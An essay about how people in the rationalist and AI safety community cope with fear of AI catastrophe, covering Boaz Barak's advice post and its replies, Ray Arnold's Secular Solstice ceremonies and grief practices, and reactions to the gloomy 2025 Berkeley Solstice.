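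The expected value of a plan is X × D + (1 − X) × V, where X is the probability of doom, D is how well life goes if doom comes, and V is how well it goes if it doesn't. If D is the same for every plan, the advice works, because the plan with the highest V is best whether X is 5% or 60%. But D can differ between plans, because there may be years to live before the doom, and a person could spend them saving for retirement or being with their children. A former hospice worker made this point in the replies, saying it is reasonable to let one's estimate of doom affect a choice such as putting family before career for a while. Gratitude is an easier decision, since a pleasant five minutes with a coffee cup is worth having whether or not doom comes.

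Many readers objected that the title's "you will be OK" is a factual claim, while most of the post is advice about how to act. Barak added a note to explain what he meant. He believes the most likely outcome is that AI greatly improves most people's lives, and he thinks people should live day to day as if they will be OK, even though they may not be. He conceded that a longer title would have been more accurate, but kept the short one.

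He was right to separate the advice from the forecast, because the advice doesn't depend on it. The forecast may even get in the way. One psychotherapist with clients in AI safety, who changed case details to protect them, describes an anxious woman whose therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational, which only makes her more anxious. The hospice worker remembered that the calmest patients were usually those who had most fully accepted that they were dying, rather than those who expected to recover. Barak called the comparison "very off the mark" because he thinks doom is far less likely than death is for a hospice patient. That is a fair reply about the odds, but it doesn't help readers who disagree with his estimate.

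Other readers said Barak had addressed the wrong fear. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told him that uncertainty was "the heart of the problem". Young people don't know whether they will have jobs, experts contradict one another, and few people have enough money to prepare for every possibility. Another reader compared him to someone on a hill telling a seaside village not to worry about a tsunami. Barak answered that extinction would threaten everyone, but he accepted that a 51-year-old professor is much safer from a bad job market than a student is. He admitted that he had addressed only some of people's worries, and "maybe not the most important part".

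Readers disagreed less about how to live from day to day. One commenter thought it more likely than not that AGI would kill everyone, but found that feeling this deeply was "very counterproductive" to their work on preventing it. The writer who had posted about turning 20 replied that people can take the danger to heart and still be productive and happy, and Barak said the two of them agreed.

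## How did hope and grief enter Arnold's later work and the Secular Solstice?

Arnold had been running an event about death and the future for six years when he wrote the essay. In December 2011, according to Royster, he and 19 friends squeezed into a New York apartment to try out a new holiday by the light of plasma balls, oil lamps and lightsabers. Arnold, a former Catholic, loved his family's Christmas Eve, when more than twenty people sang carols together. But he didn't believe the words, and he wanted equally good songs about things he thought were true.

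According to the account Arnold posted as Raemon, the evening began with many lights and silly songs such as "It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Fish Men", a nod to H. P. Lovecraft, who wrote horror stories about alien gods indifferent to humans. The group turned the lights off one by one as the songs grew darker. They blew out the last candle after a reading, then sang about a better future.

Arnold (2017) recalled in *Solstice Evolutionary Paths* that the indifferent forces in the first Solstice already included evolution and a possible unfriendly AI. He spent the next four years making the New York event more presentable to outsiders, and soon dropped the Lovecraft material. Although he had sung about unfriendly AI, it evidently didn't feel real to him until 2017, when a Go program made it so.

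The holiday spread to other cities and grew much larger. By 2016, organisers in Berkeley were planning for 300 people (*2016 Bay Area Winter Solstice*, 2016). Ceremonies differ, but Screwtape (2026), in *Secular Solstice Roundup 2026*, describes a typical one as having three parts: light, night and dawn. People first appreciate heaters, grocery stores and light bulbs. They then face disease, hunger and worse dangers, often with a "Moment of Darkness", and finish with what humanity could still achieve. "Sunset at Noon" covers the first two parts, going from a coffee cup to the end of the world, but has little of the third.

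### A conditional hope

Within weeks of the essay, Arnold wrote *Eternal Winter, Endless Light*, his Moment of Darkness speech for the New York Solstice of 2017. It starts from the same gut-level fear as the essay, this time triggered by North Korea. Soon after he moved to Berkeley, he heard that the country had tested warheads of more than 100 kilotons and had missiles that could reach the West Coast. A friend worked out that people in Berkeley would probably survive if they stayed indoors, which "wasn't especially reassuring". He said it was the first year he had felt in his gut that there were "no competent grownups somewhere" making sure things would be okay.

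He then took up a question people often asked him after Solstice: "What's the deal with the stars?" The first half of the programme is about real history and problems, and the second half is about travelling to distant stars. Some people thought he had just replaced one heaven with another, which he called a fair criticism.

Arnold said the people in the room disagreed about nearly everything in the near future, so he chose an event that nobody disputes, the death of the sun in about five billion years. By then, he said, humanity's descendants will have died out, or built systems too powerful to control that fill the universe with something hollow or horrifying, or "got our shit together". In the last case, a dying sun will be a fairly simple problem, and they will have left for the stars long before.

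This has almost no bearing on how likely the good ending is. Someone could accept all of it whether they put the chance of doom at 15% or 90%. The only part relevant to the odds is Arnold's claim that humanity is growing up, which he bases on people repeatedly looking at accepted abuses and deciding to end them. Even if that is true over centuries, it doesn't show that people will improve faster than their technology becomes dangerous. Arnold was giving his audience something to work for, but he admitted that he didn't know "whether we'll grow up in time".

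A reader who had grown up near the end of the Cold War asked what anyone should do differently as a result. Arnold replied that people should keep "a healthy psychological option" of not stressing about it too much. He knew someone who had spent years recovering and focusing on their own life, but had liked going to Solstice once a year and being asked whether they wanted to make sure the future was okay. Another reader couldn't tell whether they were overreacting when they were scared or underreacting when they weren't. The people around them were calm, but this didn't comfort the reader, who had read about bystander apathy.

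### Seven deaths a breath

For several years Arnold wrote a new speech for the darkest part of the night, based on whatever he was grieving at the time. He later decided that this was "pretty obnoxious" for a holiday, because it relied on an organiser who had just been through something terrible and could be eloquent about it. He wrote *The Meditation on Winter* for other people to repeat, and posted it in December 2022. It works best outdoors, and he asks listeners to take off their coats.

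The speaker describes someone who will freeze to death before morning. Nobody present can help, and if they could, another person would need help after that. The speaker says that about seven people die with every breath you take, which is about right if you breathe 15 times a minute and 150,000 people die each day, the figure in Arnold's 2011 report. Grieving for each of them is "impossible, and unhealthy", but Arnold thinks it is valuable to feel all that suffering as fully as one can once a year. The speaker leads seven breaths and blows out the last candle, and everyone sits in the dark for a few minutes.

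In the essay, Arnold coped by not feeling things when they seemed overwhelming. At the Solstice, he feels them on purpose, at a time he has chosen, and then stops. The change is small, but it means he looks at the problem at least once a year.

One reader looked up how many people in New York freeze to death. About 640 homeless people died in the year to mid-2022, 17 of them from exposure. On any given night, about 60,000 people slept in the city's shelters and 3,000 slept outside. The reader found those 17 deaths horrible, but was also "a little proud of humankind" for making them so rare. That rarity seems a firmer basis for hope than the stars, because people have already achieved it.

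### Grieving on purpose

Arnold had little experience of grief before the pandemic and a lot of it by the end. In *Deliberate Grieving* (2022) he defines grieving as getting his brain to accept that something important to him no longer exists, can't exist at the moment, or never existed. For him it has two stages. During orientation, which can take hours or months, he works out what is missing and what the world is like without it. Catharsis is usually quicker, and comes when he fully understands that the thing is gone. He breaks the process into five steps:

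1. He is annoyed, frustrated, afraid or defensive, and hasn't yet noticed that he needs to grieve.
2. He notices that he feels this way because he is clinging to something, and has a sinking feeling that it no longer makes sense.
3. He tells himself that it is time to grieve, often reluctantly.
4. He traces the outline of what he is clinging to and compares it with reality. Sometimes it turns out to be real and worth keeping.
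5. He lets go, often at a specific moment when the loss sinks in.

His main example is a quarrel in his household about covid rules. Months later he had recovered from the stress, but was still waking up crying about once a week. At first he thought he might want an apology, but after several weeks he realised he wanted respected elders from his community to interview everyone and decide who was at fault, even if they decided against him. But there was hardly anyone both sides respected enough, and judging the dispute properly would have taken more time than it was worth in the middle of a pandemic. While talking to a friend, he saw he was never going to get this kind of justice. He cried and felt relieved, though he wasn't fully healed.

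If Arnold had shut out painful feelings, as he used to, he might never have found out what he wanted. Deliberate grieving, like noticing confusion, starts from a faint discomfort, which he treats as information. It is also easy to practise on small losses, such as a colleague rejecting his design for a web page.

Arnold considered calling this "letting go", but Logan Strohl persuaded him that people confuse letting go with giving up. In Strohl's account, a person who grieves learns to live without something while still remembering how valuable it was.

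John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, took a different approach. Speaking as his "Inner Villain", he said that a lot of grieving is performance, and that people can sometimes replace it with ruthlessness by choosing what matters most and sacrificing the rest without drama. His model was a thousand-year-old lich king in the web novel *Mother of Learning*, who realises that he is in a simulation and that his enemies are there to extract information from him. Within seconds he blows up his own soul to stop them.

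This could save a lot of time in an argument about a web page, where the options are clear and the only difficulty is accepting one. It would have helped less in the covid quarrel, because Arnold spent most of that time working out what he had lost, and people can't ruthlessly sacrifice something they haven't identified. A person who already copes by not feeling things could also carry on doing so and call it ruthlessness, which sounds nobler.

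Arnold took much longer to grieve bigger losses. At the end of 2021 he was grieving for his idea of community and trying to decide what he owed to the fight against existential risk. He and a few close friends sat by a fire for about an hour, mostly in silence, with no planned return to the light. Afterwards he felt that about a third of his "heavy melancholy" had gone. A second dark ritual a year later brought him most of the way to feeling whole, and he still felt mostly fine a year after that. Four or five people thanked him privately for the post, more than had thanked him for anything else he had written.

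He also came to think that the post oversold his method. A few months after publishing it, he added that major griefs were messy and followed no set schedule, and that he didn't really know what to do about them. His own grief had taken more than a year. People often recover in that time anyway, so it is hard to say how much the fires helped, although he noticed relief right after each one.

Grieving over AI is also difficult because nobody knows whether the loss will happen. Orientation means learning what the world is really like, and someone who thinks extinction has a 15% or even a 60% chance can't finish doing that. Arnold recognised the gap and planned a post on "Pre Grieving in the face of uncertainty".

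Some of Arnold's losses to AI were already certain, though. In *Things I've Grieved* (2024), he lists the idea that he could live in a small, cute village, doing small, cute village things, and ignore the existential risk that threatened it. He had decided that morality would never require him to be a hero, but found that no other kind of life suited him for long. He could grieve for the village life without knowing whether the world would end. He warns readers not to rush their grief, because people who try to skip to moving on can end up "subtly broken". He had looked each time for a way to avoid the loss altogether.

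### The 2025 Solstice

On 6 December 2025, Arnold sat on the edge of a dark stage in Berkeley and told nearly 500 people, "I don't think we're gonna make it." According to Royster, Arnold said it might be the last Solstice.

In the 2017 essay, Arnold gave AI a 15% chance of killing everyone within fifteen years, or about 10% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. His estimate had since passed 50%. For comparison, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

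Arnold explained his aims in *Follow-through on Bay Solstice* (2025). He wanted people to grieve in advance for a world that AI might destroy, so that a vague fear of it would have less power over them. He did not want to convert anyone, and he expected fewer than a quarter of the audience to be as pessimistic as he was. He also thought Solstice had to address the question of human survival at least once, or else somebody had to say openly that it wasn't going to.

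The evening started with Monty Python's "Always Look on the Bright Side of Life", and the chandeliers dimmed slightly with each sadder item. After Arnold's speech and a song called "The Last Lifeboat", the lights gradually came back and the songs grew more defiant. Robert Miles, an AI safety researcher with a popular YouTube channel, adapted a 1948 essay by C. S. Lewis about living under the threat of nuclear war. He advised people to carry on working, singing, playing with children and calling elected representatives, and to "let the AI find you doing well". Boaz Barak's advice is similar, but Miles was speaking to an audience that had just heard they would probably die.

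Several people then spoke about how they lived in a possibly doomed world. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue". Arnold had also wanted a speaker who didn't work on existential risk, which he considers a legitimate choice, but the people he asked felt the event wasn't right for them. This was a serious gap, because most people who fear AI don't work on it and have no plans to.

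Arnold found another gap three months before the event, when he gave the script to Anthropic's AI model Claude and asked what was missing. Claude replied that there were songs about dread and resolve, but nothing about the ordinary daily work of trying to solve the problem. Arnold agreed. Claude wrote a song and a speech about that work. The song wasn't very good, but Arnold liked the speech, in which a researcher gets a result she can't interpret, says "So… Tuesday, I guess?" and goes back to work. He cut the segment because the evening was already too long.

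The feedback was mostly good. Arnold told Royster that a small minority felt "alienated" or "annoyed", and many others found the event moving or even "healing". Amanda Luce, who had worried beforehand that the event would put off newcomers, wrote, "that service was for us".

One person who had loved the 2024 Solstice left this one angry and sad, and called it "Depression as a service". The middle hour brought back grief they thought they had dealt with, and the hopeful part seemed "weakly argued" by comparison. They were still glad Arnold had tried it.

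Arnold had rehearsed three times in front of people he expected to dislike the theme, and was still revising a speech in the last half hour. Even so, some of the audience left halfway through, so they heard the despair but missed the part meant to help with it. Arnold thought his biggest mistake was not telling people at the start of the dark section how hard he had worked to leave them better off. He apologised to anyone who left feeling worse and offered them a conversation or a refund. A warning might have persuaded more people to stay, but putting some of the help before the worst part would have been safer.

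Arnold says that repeating the theme every year would be "a bad mistake". Ozy Brennan's 2024 Solstice was about the daily lives of people who don't expect to change the future, and Arnold would like organisers to keep choosing different audiences. New York will hold its next Solstice on 19 December 2026, and Boston on 2 January. Screwtape's general description of the ceremony mentions dangers from science but doesn't name AI.

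### Is it too gloomy, or too proud?

Someone who skipped the 2025 Solstice told Arnold that it was unhealthy for the rationalists' biggest holiday to be about sadness. The person said that people could gain status by being sad in public, and that speakers seemed to compete over how much they could make the audience cry. Arnold took this seriously. He thinks rationalists are about as pessimistic as the evidence warrants, but that something may still be wrong with their culture. He thinks they were right to lock down early in the pandemic, but that a year later many were still following rules that were probably too cautious.

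Jeffrey Heninger, a Christian who works at an AI safety office, had nearly the opposite complaint about the hopeful part. He attended the Berkeley Solstice in 2023, and in *General Thoughts on Secular Solstice* (2024) he compares it with a story from his tradition in which hardship humbles people and they turn to God. At Solstice, he writes, people descend into the same darkness but come out proud, sure that humanity will solve all its problems by itself. He also found it jarring to hear songs about a glorious future built with powerful AI on the same night as warnings that AI could kill everyone. He suggests that people might consider having different hopes if their current ones are killing them.

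A Solstice organiser from Boston replied that the holiday depends on the idea that humanity has no "plot armor", the protection that keeps the hero of a story alive. Christianity teaches that everything will be all right in the end, the organiser said, so Heninger's request would defeat the holiday's purpose. Heninger answered that he had no hope of changing the main story. He mostly wanted organisers to drop the gratuitous digs at religion and give Christians some credit. That would be a small concession, especially as Solstice borrows so much from church services.

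The charge of pride doesn't fit Arnold's speeches very well. In 2017 he told people that humanity might not grow up in time, and in 2025 that it probably wouldn't survive. Heninger also objects that speakers in 2023 made the audience more worried about AI by treating the danger as common knowledge instead of arguing for it, and this applies to Arnold more directly. Heninger guessed that the median person in the room put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, compared with about 5% for AI researchers and 0.5% for forecasters.

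Arnold agrees that organisers shouldn't use a "somewhat-hypnotic arc" to shape what people believe. But when the founder of a holiday sits in the dark and says, with his voice breaking, that humanity isn't going to make it, some listeners will probably become more pessimistic, even if he doesn't intend it. Organisers could check by asking people before and after the event to estimate humanity's chances.

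Zvi Mowshowitz was there and already agreed with Arnold about the odds. In *Little Echo* (2025) he writes that humanity is "not the favorite". Yet in the middle of the event he kept hearing the slogan "I believe that we will win" in his head. It came from an advertisement for the US men's team at the 2014 World Cup, which he notes the team did not win.

Until the autumn of 2017, Arnold believed in the danger without feeling it. Mowshowitz expects to lose but feels that he will win. This may be good for someone who spends most days reading alarming news about AI, because the feeling keeps him working, and he says he still acts according to the odds.
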